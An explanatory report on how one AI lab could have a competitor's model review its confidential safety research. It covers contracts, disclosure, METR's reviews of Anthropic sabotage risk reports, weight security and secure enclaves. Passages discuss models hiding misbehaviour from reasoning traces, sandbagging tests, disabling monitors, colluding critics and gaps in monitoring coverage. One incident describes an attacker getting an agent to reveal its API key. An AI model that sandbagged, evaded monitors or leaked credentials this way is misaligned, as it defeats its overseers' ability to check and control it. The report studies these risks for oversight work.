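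The companies also restrict their strongest models voluntarily. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Restrictions may become more common. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all proposed bodies that could limit access to dangerous models.

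### Causes and warning

| Case | Main cause | Warning to customers | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Commercial rivalry and scarce computing power | Less than a week | Other hosts, or users' own Claude accounts |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Alleged breach of terms | None reported | Possibly Claude, for benchmarking and safety evaluations |
| xAI, January 2026 | Alleged breach of terms and commercial rivalry | None | Other companies' models |
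| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order on security grounds | None | Older Claude models |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request on security grounds | About a day, before the launch | Earlier GPT models |
| Cursor, August 2026 | New owner that OpenAI distrusted, and commercial rivalry | 76 days | Users' own OpenAI accounts |

Of the customers that lost access, only OpenAI and xAI lost it over their own alleged conduct, so obeying the terms doesn't guarantee continued access. The only customer that got a long warning had a custom contract. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's cloud switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them, so a European lab can't rely on the law to make up for a weak contract.

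### A separate account for safety work

Lab A's safety team should have its own account with Lab B, under a separate agreement stating that a breach elsewhere in Lab A is not a reason to suspend that account. Without this clause, a separate account would give little protection. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, let it suspend all of a customer's access over one suspected breach.

To make the separation real, Lab A's product engineers should also have no access to the account. Lab A should find out whether they already use Lab B's models through coding tools, as xAI's staff did, because a dispute over that use could begin before the safety team knew about it.

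A separate account protects the review from other people's mistakes at Lab A, but not if Lab B stops supplying competitors, by choice or under a government order. Lab A might regain access sooner after an order restricting use by nationality if it already knows who uses the account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, raises the need for such internal controls. These controls would not have preserved anyone's access in June, when Anthropic turned the models off for all users.

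### A notice period long enough to finish

The right notice period depends on how long the review takes. Suppose the critic takes a week to go through the dossier, Lab A takes five weeks to check the objections and rerun experiments, and a second round takes another four weeks, for a total of 70 days. Cursor's 76 days would just cover the review, but Anthropic's standard 30 days would run out while Lab A was still checking the first objections.

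Lab A could ask to keep access for 90 days or until the review ends. The clause should apply even if Lab A changes owner, given what happened to Windsurf and Cursor. Lab B will probably insist on the right to suspend an account immediately if it suspects distillation. Lab A can reasonably ask for written reasons and a quick chance to respond.

A notice period protects Lab A against a commercial decision to end the contract, but it can't delay a government order. It also doesn't entitle Lab A to newer models, which OpenAI withheld from Cursor during the notice period. Lab A can reduce the damage from a sudden cutoff by having the critic read the whole dossier in the first week and saving everything it writes, so that only the follow-up would be lost.

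### A fixed model version

Lab A also needs the same version of the critic for both rounds, so it can compare the results. The agreement should name an exact version and require Lab B to keep it running until the review is over.

Naming the version isn't enough. When Fable 5 returned, it had the same name, but a new classifier was sending some of its work to Opus 4.8. Lab B should therefore promise to announce changes to the safeguards and to identify which model answered each request. Lab A can check for changes itself by giving the critic the same 50 transcripts at the start of each round and comparing the results. A government may still require new safeguards immediately, as happened in June, in which case Lab A can only measure the difference they make.

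### A second supplier

A second supplier could be another company that hosts the same model, or another lab with a different model. A second host helps when the original provider is short of computing power or ends a direct contract. Windsurf quickly found other hosts for Claude 3.x, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, although they couldn't meet all its demand at first. A second host doesn't help when the model itself is restricted, as when the June order also stopped access to Fable 5 through the cloud companies.

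A backup model from a different lab protects against losing access through a dispute with Lab B or an order aimed at Lab B's models, but it may not be as good a critic. From June 26 to June 30, 2026, Fable 5 was unavailable and only approved partners could use GPT-5.6. A lab that had chosen Anthropic first and OpenAI second would have had to fall back on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

A second critic would cost little. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists a launch price of $5 per million input tokens. At that price, reading all 40,000 transcripts would cost about $1,000, excluding output. Lab A could begin by giving both critics the same sample of 2,000, which the second would read for about $50. If the lab later had to switch, it would already know how the two critics' judgements differ. Confidentiality is a bigger concern than the price, because a second competitor would receive some or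 all of the dossier.

### An open-weight fallback

An open-weight model is the only critic on this list that no provider can switch off. Lab A should download one, test it on part of the dossier and save a copy before the review starts. Lab A can then use the same version for as long as it needs to, whatever happens to its relationship with Lab B.

The fallback may find fewer faults than Lab B's best model, and using it could become legally risky if it is Chinese, as many of the strongest open-weight models are. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that in 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce threatened to respond if the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies for alleged distillation. Lab A would still have its copy of the model after such sanctions, but its lawyers might tell it to stop using it. A fallback from a developer in Lab A's own country would avoid that risk.

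## Deciding what confidential research the critic may see

Lab A can keep most of its training methods secret and still get a useful review if it gives the critic the code and logs behind the main experiments, along with a description of what it has left out. A critic given only a polished report can assess the argument but little of the evidence.

### What Lab A may want to withhold

Lab A will probably guard its training methods most closely, because Lab B could copy them. But the critic needs to know some of them to check claims about why the model behaves well. Suppose the report argues that the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering, would reveal any plan to misbehave. That argument is weak if training penalised traces that mentioned misbehaviour, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning it. The critic may not be able to tell from the traces alone whether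 this happened, so it has to know how the training worked.

Details of unreleased capabilities would help the critic judge whether the new model is as limited, or as similar to its predecessor, as the report claims. Lab B would also learn from them how much progress Lab A had made.

The critic has to read the private test questions to find wrong answer keys and questions that a model could easily recognise as part of a test. Lab A keeps these questions secret because a model trained on them can score well from memory. Lab A could show the critic 50 random questions from each test and then retire them.

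Weaknesses in safeguards are hard to share because the facts a critic needs would also help an attacker. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. A critic that didn't know the 10% figure might assume monitoring covered everything. If Lab A can fix a weakness quickly, it may prefer to do so before disclosing it.

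Leaked details about hazardous biology or cyberattacks could harm the public. But the critic would need to see the model's actual answers to judge whether they would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and acknowledged that it lacked expertise in those fields. A rival's model might have that expertise, although Lab B's safeguards could stop the model from using it.

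Customer data would let the critic check whether Lab A's monitoring misses misbehaviour in real use. However, Lab A's contracts and privacy law may forbid sharing customers' conversations with a competitor, and deleting names may not be enough when a customer's code identifies the company. Lab A can largely avoid this problem because its 40,000 transcripts come from tests.

### A ladder of disclosure

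*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, which lets auditors send a model prompts and read its answers but not look inside it. The paper contrasts this with white-box access, which includes the weights and the model's internal activity, and outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and the results of internal tests.

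Most of Lab A's dossier is outside-the-box material, which Casper and colleagues say auditors need to evaluate a developer's methods or data, or to use its source code. Even with a full copy of the weights, an auditor could not tell that a script had dropped failed runs.

Documents alone can't show that the model behaves as they describe. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because this provides concrete evidence about the system itself. But a critic of safety research would normally start with the documents and get access to the model last, if at all.

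| What the critic gets | Errors it could find | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Conclusions that don't follow, figures that conflict between documents | Steps and results that Lab A never published |
| Redacted report | Claims with no experiment behind them, gaps in the full argument | Faults in the blacked-out steps |
| Unredacted report | Weak assumptions about training, public claims that overstate the private evidence | Mistakes made before the results reached the report |
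| Code and logs | Dropped runs, faulty scoring, unrepresentative examples | Behaviour that no test prompted |
| Live access to the model | Results that don't repeat, behaviour that the original tests missed | Very rare failures, or behaviour the model hides when it recognises a test |

Two problems in the Opus 4.6 report show why code and logs are useful. Anthropic had used a language model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A person at Anthropic then did a basic check that those tasks looked no worse than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the report stated, which made METR slightly less concerned about the model but slightly more suspicious of the other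 experiments.

METR knew about these problems because Anthropic told it. A critic with access to the logs could have counted the failed scans itself, and with the code it might have found the faulty experiments. METR also recommended using several language models for important reviews such as the scan, ideally with people checking their judgements, in case one model missed something or colluded with another. It did not say the models should come from different companies.

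Lab A can disclose the items in the table out of order. Code that scores a test may be much less valuable to a competitor than two sentences about training. Lab A could therefore offer the full argument with its training methods summarised, the evaluation code, and every non-hazardous test transcript. It could then add live access for the few experiments the critic most doubts.

Outside reviewers can already see more than they could when Casper and colleagues wrote. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR later spent eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff assessing research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is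 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even then, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

### One survey at several levels of disclosure

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. In its sabotage risk report, it wrote that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. That sentence gives a reader little to object to except the small sample.

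The system card, a public document that describes the model and its tests, gave a less clear-cut account. At first, three people answered that a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five. METR wrote that all five then changed their answers, and it worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

Anthropic also privately shared the survey questions with METR for its review of the automated-R&D section, published in May 2026. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have counted as not believing the claim. The survey's title also described it as a test for a particular risk threshold, and its most important table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards answers that made the model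 look weaker.

Anthropic then told METR that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. So the claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold was inaccurate, as was METR's earlier statement that all five had changed their answers. METR still had only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

METR found the report's evidence inadequate in large part because of these problems with the survey. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, so ruling out full automation was not enough. METR agreed that the risk was very low only because it had other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Lab A's new model has no such record, so the critic would depend more heavily on the dossier.

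### The 2025 pilot and its assurance checklist

In its first sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through actions of their own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the confidential material that Anthropic shared with METR: the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous capabilities.

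METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions on which it expected its assessment to depend. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. The list included these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability.
- The model had no surprising abilities or tools that METR didn't know about.
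- Anthropic knew of no reason why the reasoning traces would look misleadingly innocent.
- Nobody had observed the model deliberately doing badly on tests.
- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.

METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR did not get permission to publish them.

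In its first answer to the checklist, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR might never have learned this if it had accepted the first answer. A critic with the training code could look for such pressure directly, but that code is among the things Lab A least wants to share.

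METR also described what it could not verify. Anthropic let METR interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but it had managed to interview only one by the time it published, and that person's account didn't substantially conflict with the answers. METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which Anthropic used to argue that the new model was not dramatically more capable.

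Even so, the exchange improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. After Anthropic dealt with many of the objections, the published version listed 12, three of them significant.

### How METR judged the redactions

In its reviews of both sabotage risk reports, METR compared the redacted text with the original and asked four questions:

1. How much did Anthropic redact, and what kind of information was it?
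2. Did the publicly stated reasons justify the redactions?
3. Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's?
4. Did any of them affect METR's disagreements with the report?

In the pilot, Anthropic redacted small amounts of technical detail about how it filtered data, trained models and changed them between generations. METR agreed that the details could plausibly help competitors, but recommended that Anthropic summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability, which Anthropic did in the final version. Lab A could do the same for the critic by replacing a secret number with a statement of what the number rules out.

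The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

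Redactions mattered much more in METR's October 2026 assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is probably because a reviewer can often judge whether a model is likely to sabotage its developer without knowing exactly how it was trained, while a study of how fast a lab is progressing is largely about what its competitors most want to know. Lab A wants to use its new model widely in its own research, so its report will probably contain some of both kinds of material.

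Counting redactions can also understate how much is missing. The automated-R&D section had no specific redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. The public and private versions of the August 2026 risk report also differed in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. A critic that read only the public version would see a firmer claim than Anthropic made in private, with no redaction marking the difference.

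Outsiders cannot easily check a review that relies on secret evidence. In November 2026 a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that it could not provide the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

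The terms of a review also affect what the reviewer can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 and automated-R&D reviews, but did not. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its confidential information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Lab B would have a similar need to protect a relationship, although its model would not.

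### How missing material can mislead a critic

Suppose Lab A reports that its new model tried to disable a monitor in too few of 4,000 test runs to matter, but redacts the number. The critic might object that the number is missing, which Lab A already knows. It might accept that the behaviour was rare. Or it might guess a number from similar studies and treat it as if it came from the report.

METR's reviewers had the first problem even with the unredacted Opus 4.6 report, because Anthropic had left some results out. METR dropped three objections after Anthropic gave private explanations. One objection was about a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic had written only that it had not got the model to perform at its best and had little confidence in the results. METR wanted the score as well, and withdrew the objection when Anthropic confirmed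 the score was low.

Missing information can also hide a real weakness. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5. METR learned privately how the scale and training had changed. Based on this and its own uncertain test results, it concluded that Opus 4.5's good behaviour was not strong evidence about Opus 4.6. A critic who didn't know about those changes would have had less reason to object.

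Guessing what a redaction hides may be a greater danger with a model than with METR's staff, because language models sometimes state plausible guesses as facts. METR's cases involved people, so they don't show how often a model would make any of these mistakes. Lab A could find out by blacking out ten passages that aren't secret and giving the critic both versions. Objections raised only to the redacted version are probably false alarms, and those raised only to the full version show what the redactions kept the critic from noticing. Reading 120 pages would cost less than a dollar at the Fable 5.2 price, excluding output, so Lab A could repeat the comparison many times.

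### Listing what Lab A has withheld

Lab A should give the critic a list of everything relevant that it has withheld, including evidence that never appeared in the report. Each entry should identify the claims that depend on the missing material. One might read:

> Two sentences on page 47 have been withheld because they describe how training scored the model's reasoning traces, which is commercially sensitive. The omission affects claims 3 and 7. Lab A's internal review team has read the full passage.

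The critic's instructions should tell it not to guess what the withheld passage contains. If an objection depends on the passage, the critic should phrase it as a question, such as "Did training ever penalise a trace for mentioning misbehaviour?" It should also list which of Lab A's conclusions it cannot assess without the answer. That would stop Lab A from presenting a review of part of the evidence as an endorsement of the whole report.

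METR included a table of this kind in its October 2026 assessment, showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Lab A and Lab B could agree to give the same right to whoever publishes the critic's findings.

A detailed list can itself give away secrets. METR found it hard to describe some of Anthropic's redactions clearly without revealing information it had agreed to keep confidential. Lab B would learn from an entry such as "results of the new memory system" that Lab A had one. METR (2026) similarly warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. Lab A can use broader descriptions for its most sensitive entries and treat the list as part of the confidential dossier.

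### Someone who can answer the critic's questions

Lab A should also appoint a trusted person to answer the critic's questions about the unredacted dossier. This person should have read the dossier but not helped write the report. For each question, they could reveal the missing fact, say only that it resolves the objection, or say that the objection still stands.

The third answer matters most, because Lab A will be tempted to dismiss an objection by saying that its reply is confidential. If the withheld passage doesn't answer the objection, the trusted person must be free to record that, even if they can't explain why.

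The trusted person's answers also need checking. Anthropic's first answer about pressure on the reasoning traces was wrong, and METR's follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunications about its training methods. When a question could change the report's conclusion, the trusted person should look at the underlying code or logs instead of asking the team that wrote the report. A second person could answer the same questions without seeing the first set of answers, much as METR tried to do with its interviews.

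Lab A will have to limit the number of questions. METR asked more than two dozen about the Opus 4.6 report, some of which took several exchanges to settle. A model could easily generate 200. Answering them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, so the critic should rank its questions by how much the answers could affect the conclusion.

Both the questions and the critic's findings may repeat confidential details, so Lab A has to restrict who reads them. METR, for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs. Lab A could similarly limit the critic's output to the trusted person and a few researchers, and release each finding more widely once someone has checked it for secrets.

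A trusted person paid by Lab A still has a stake in the review's outcome. An independent evaluator would be more credible to outsiders, particularly when reporting that an objection has been resolved for reasons nobody can publish.

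## Choosing where the critic runs

If Lab A wants the critic to read the whole dossier without a competitor seeing it, it should run an open-weight model on its own computers. If it wants Lab B's best closed model, in practice it has to use Lab B's API today and decide how much of the dossier it is willing to send. Special hardware can in principle hide the dossier from Lab B and the weights from Lab A. Google tried this in 2026 with one of its smaller models, but no published pilot has used a leading lab's strongest model or tested the setup on reviewing research.

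### What each lab could lose

Lab B's weights are the easier of the two to guard. A leading model takes up terabytes, so stealing it takes time and creates a lot of network traffic. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, also points out that most users never need to read a model's weights directly. So a lab can keep the weights behind an interface that lets people run the model but makes it hard to copy.

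Lab A's dossier is small, and people have to read it to do their work. At about four characters per token, 200 million tokens of transcripts are roughly 800 megabytes and would fit on a USB stick. An employee could memorise the two sentences about training that Lab A most wants to hide. A later RAND report on protecting research insights calls them "far harder to contain" than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise.

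Losing Lab B's weights would probably do more lasting damage than leaking Lab A's secrets. Lab B could neither get the copy back nor enforce its safeguards on it, while Lab A's secrets lose value as competitors discover the same methods. Developers would therefore rather have outsiders send text in than send weights out. OpenAI gave this reason for offering outsiders its best models only through an API, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

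The table compares the four places where the critic could run, with the cloud option split according to whether the machines have special protection.

| Where the critic runs | Who could copy the weights | Who could copy the dossier | Main cost to Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B's API | Lab B and its cloud host, as now | Lab B and its cloud host | About $1,600 to read the transcripts once |
| Lab A's computers, using Lab B's weights | Lab A as well as Lab B | Lab A only | Hardware, and security good enough to satisfy Lab B |
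| A cloud host's ordinary machines | The host, and whichever lab manages the machines | The host, and whichever lab manages the machines | Rented hardware and a three-way contract |
| A cloud host's trusted execution environment | Nobody new, unless the hardware or the agreed software fails | Nobody new, unless the hardware or the agreed software fails | Rented hardware, and staff time to agree on the software |
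| Lab A's computers, using an open-weight model | Anyone, because the weights are public | Lab A only | Hardware, and possibly a weaker critic |

### Sending the dossier to Lab B's API

An API connection encrypts text on its way to the provider, but the provider then decrypts it for the model to process. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects organisations with secret test questions, since the developer receives in plain text any questions sent through its API. Contracts and no-logging promises have long kept such questions confidential, but a mistake could still let them leak into a later model's training data. Lab A has the same problem with its dossier, and also has to worry about Lab B's staff reading it.

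A provider's retention terms set how long it keeps customers' prompts and the model's answers, and what it may do with them. Some business customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to store this material once it has handled the request. This protects Lab A if Lab B keeps its promise, because neither someone who later breaks into Lab B nor an employee looking through old logs will find the dossier there.

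However, even with zero retention, Lab B's computers hold the text while the model works on it, which may take hours for a long dossier. Lab A also can't check from outside that Lab B has kept its promise not to store the text, since the critic's answers would be the same if an engineer had accidentally left logging on.

Nor does zero retention mean that only the critic examines the text. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Lab A's transcripts about weapons could well set off this monitoring. Before it sends anything, Lab A should get written answers to these questions:

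- Does Lab B keep a request that its monitoring has flagged, and may a person read it?
- Does zero retention cover uploaded files, saved agent sessions and cached text, or only ordinary prompts and answers?
- Does it bind the cloud company that hosts the model?
- What does Lab B record about each request even when it deletes the text?
- Will Lab B tell Lab A if it discovers that it stored something by mistake?

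Lab A should also ask for a ban on training with its material, because a provider could in theory train on text without keeping the original. Once all these terms are in writing, Lab A can reasonably use the API for anything that would do it only modest harm if Lab B's researchers saw it.

### How securely a lab stores its weights

Lab B could instead send its weights to Lab A, if Lab A can protect them. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably withstand. The labs can use these levels as shared terms when discussing Lab A's security.

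| Level | Attacks the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

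RAND lists security measures for each level as guidance, but has no scheme for certifying that a lab meets them. Leading labs don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although this was likely to become less common. A lab that allowed this would fall short even of SL2, which calls for storing weights only on servers. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for AI data centres, appeared only in 2026.

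Lab B should require at least SL3 at Lab A's site. SL2 assumes insiders are not a threat, but here the insiders work for a competitor. SL3 includes guarded or locked data centres, dedicated devices for the weights, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, and an interface that makes copying difficult. It also limits how many requests one set of credentials can make, which hinders distillation. Lab A would need an exception to this limit, because a critic reading 40,000 transcripts makes many requests.

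Even if Lab A's security is as good as Lab B's, a second copy adds risk because a thief needs to steal only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of losing the weights each year, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one site loses them is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%. If Lab A's weaker security raises its chance to 5%, the total rises to about 7%. A second site also has its own administrators, suppliers and backups, and Lab B can't fix a security hole there itself. RAND advises labs to centralise all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored systems.

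Lab B has little precedent for making an exception. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret. They note that evaluators who get close access tend to have deep relationships with the developer, and some are its employees. Lab A is a competitor, so Lab B has even more reason to refuse.

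### Break-ins during 2026

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT systems among those affected. Anthropic confirmed limited access. The exposed material included meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and Slack messages, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day.

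The incident suggests that Lab A needs to protect more than the computer the critic runs on. If staff discuss the critic's findings in meetings and on Slack, some of the most sensitive parts of the dossier will end up in the kind of system that Cathedral reached. Lab A should keep the findings on the machine used for the review and send colleagues a reference number instead of the text.

In another intrusion, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models, which they had learned through a hack of Mercor, a supplier that recruits people to give feedback on AI. They could use the model but are not reported to have copied its weights. Seemingly harmless information from a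 supplier had helped them get around Anthropic's restrictions.

METR (2026) describes two incidents of its own that it considers near-misses. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine, using a dashboard that AI had helped write. A flaw in the dashboard silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked an agent to reveal its API key, and used the stolen key to run public models for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000 had the developer not given METR free credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use many tokens and produce many odd error messages, and because nobody could set a spending limit on the key.

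Lab A's safety team could easily make the same mistake, because a review of 200 million tokens makes heavy usage look normal. The team should use a separate key for the review, set a spending cap a little above the expected cost, and keep the key off personal machines. If Lab B stores files or past sessions under the account, someone who stole the key might be able to read part of the dossier as well as run up a bill.

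In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally made one of its databases searchable through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but some output from sensitive ones had got into it by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

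None of these intruders is known to have stolen a leading model's weights. They mostly reached, or nearly reached, business records, API keys and evaluation results. A dossier is more like those than like a terabyte of weights in a guarded data centre.

### A review inside a trusted execution environment

A cloud company could host the review so that neither lab has to send its secrets to the other. On ordinary machines, though, the host can read everything. A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, is meant to prevent this by keeping data encrypted in memory and letting outsiders verify which software is running.

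Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since changed its name to Irregular. The design treats the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that provides the machines as three parties who don't trust one another. Combined with the procedure that Trask and colleagues used in their pilot, it suggests how Lab A and Lab B could carry out a review:

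1. **Agree on the software.** Both labs read the source code of the program that will load the model, give it the dossier and return the critique. Each then builds the program separately and checks that the results are identical. If only Lab B built it, Lab A couldn't be sure that Lab B hadn't added a hidden function to copy the dossier.
2. **Start the enclave.** One lab rents the machine and starts the program. That lab can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. Lab A should be the one to rent it, so that Lab B can't end the review halfway through.
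3. **Check the attestation.** As each layer of software loads, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets built into the chip. Each lab checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the program it approved. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
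4. **Load the weights and the dossier.** Lab B has already put an encrypted copy of its weights on the host's storage. Its key server releases the decryption key only after checking the attestation, and encrypts that key so that only this enclave can use it. Lab A encrypts the dossier for the enclave in the same way.
5. **Run the critic.** The enclave decrypts the weights and the dossier inside protected memory, where the host's operating system can't read them. The critic runs on a graphics chip with similar protection, and the text and weights stay encrypted on their way between the two chips.
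6. **Release the critique only.** The program encrypts the critique for Lab A and sends nothing else out. It then shuts down, which destroys the temporary key that protected the memory.

Agreeing on the software is hard because Lab B may regard the code that runs its model as a secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting a lab hide parts of its code if a tool can verify that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Lab A would then know that the hidden code can't leak the dossier, without learning how Lab B's model works.

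Lab B would no longer see what Lab A is doing with the model, so it couldn't notice distillation. The two labs could write limits into the program, such as a maximum of 300 findings of up to 200 words each. They could also run Lab B's misuse classifier inside the enclave, where it could block a request without showing Lab B the text.

An enclave could also help keep the critic unchanged between rounds. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes having a model assess grant proposals inside a trusted execution environment. That task is closer to reviewing research than a benchmark test is. The paper points to a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt it has approved, so that outsiders can verify them. With similar checks, Lab A could show that the same critic, with the same instructions,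 read both versions of its report.

However, a critic in an enclave can't freely use the internet or contact Lab A's other systems. If the critique requires rerunning an experiment on Lab A's new model, Lab A must either put that model in the enclave too or run the experiment outside and load the results in the next round.

### The enclave pilots

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute tested the process using public stand-ins for their secrets. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released years earlier, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took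 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest proposing, checking and approving the code.

The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that either would trust it with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges this and describes protecting both sides' actual confidential material as the central milestone that the 2024 test missed.

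Google DeepMind reached that milestone in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without Google seeing their prompts or the evaluators seeing the model's weights. In one test, AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI, used prompts that no model had ever processed. They came from the industry group MLCommons and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves. In the other test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts.

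The protection slows a graphics chip by less than 5%, according to earlier work that Trask and colleagues cite. That would add about $80 to a $1,600 review. The legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing did.

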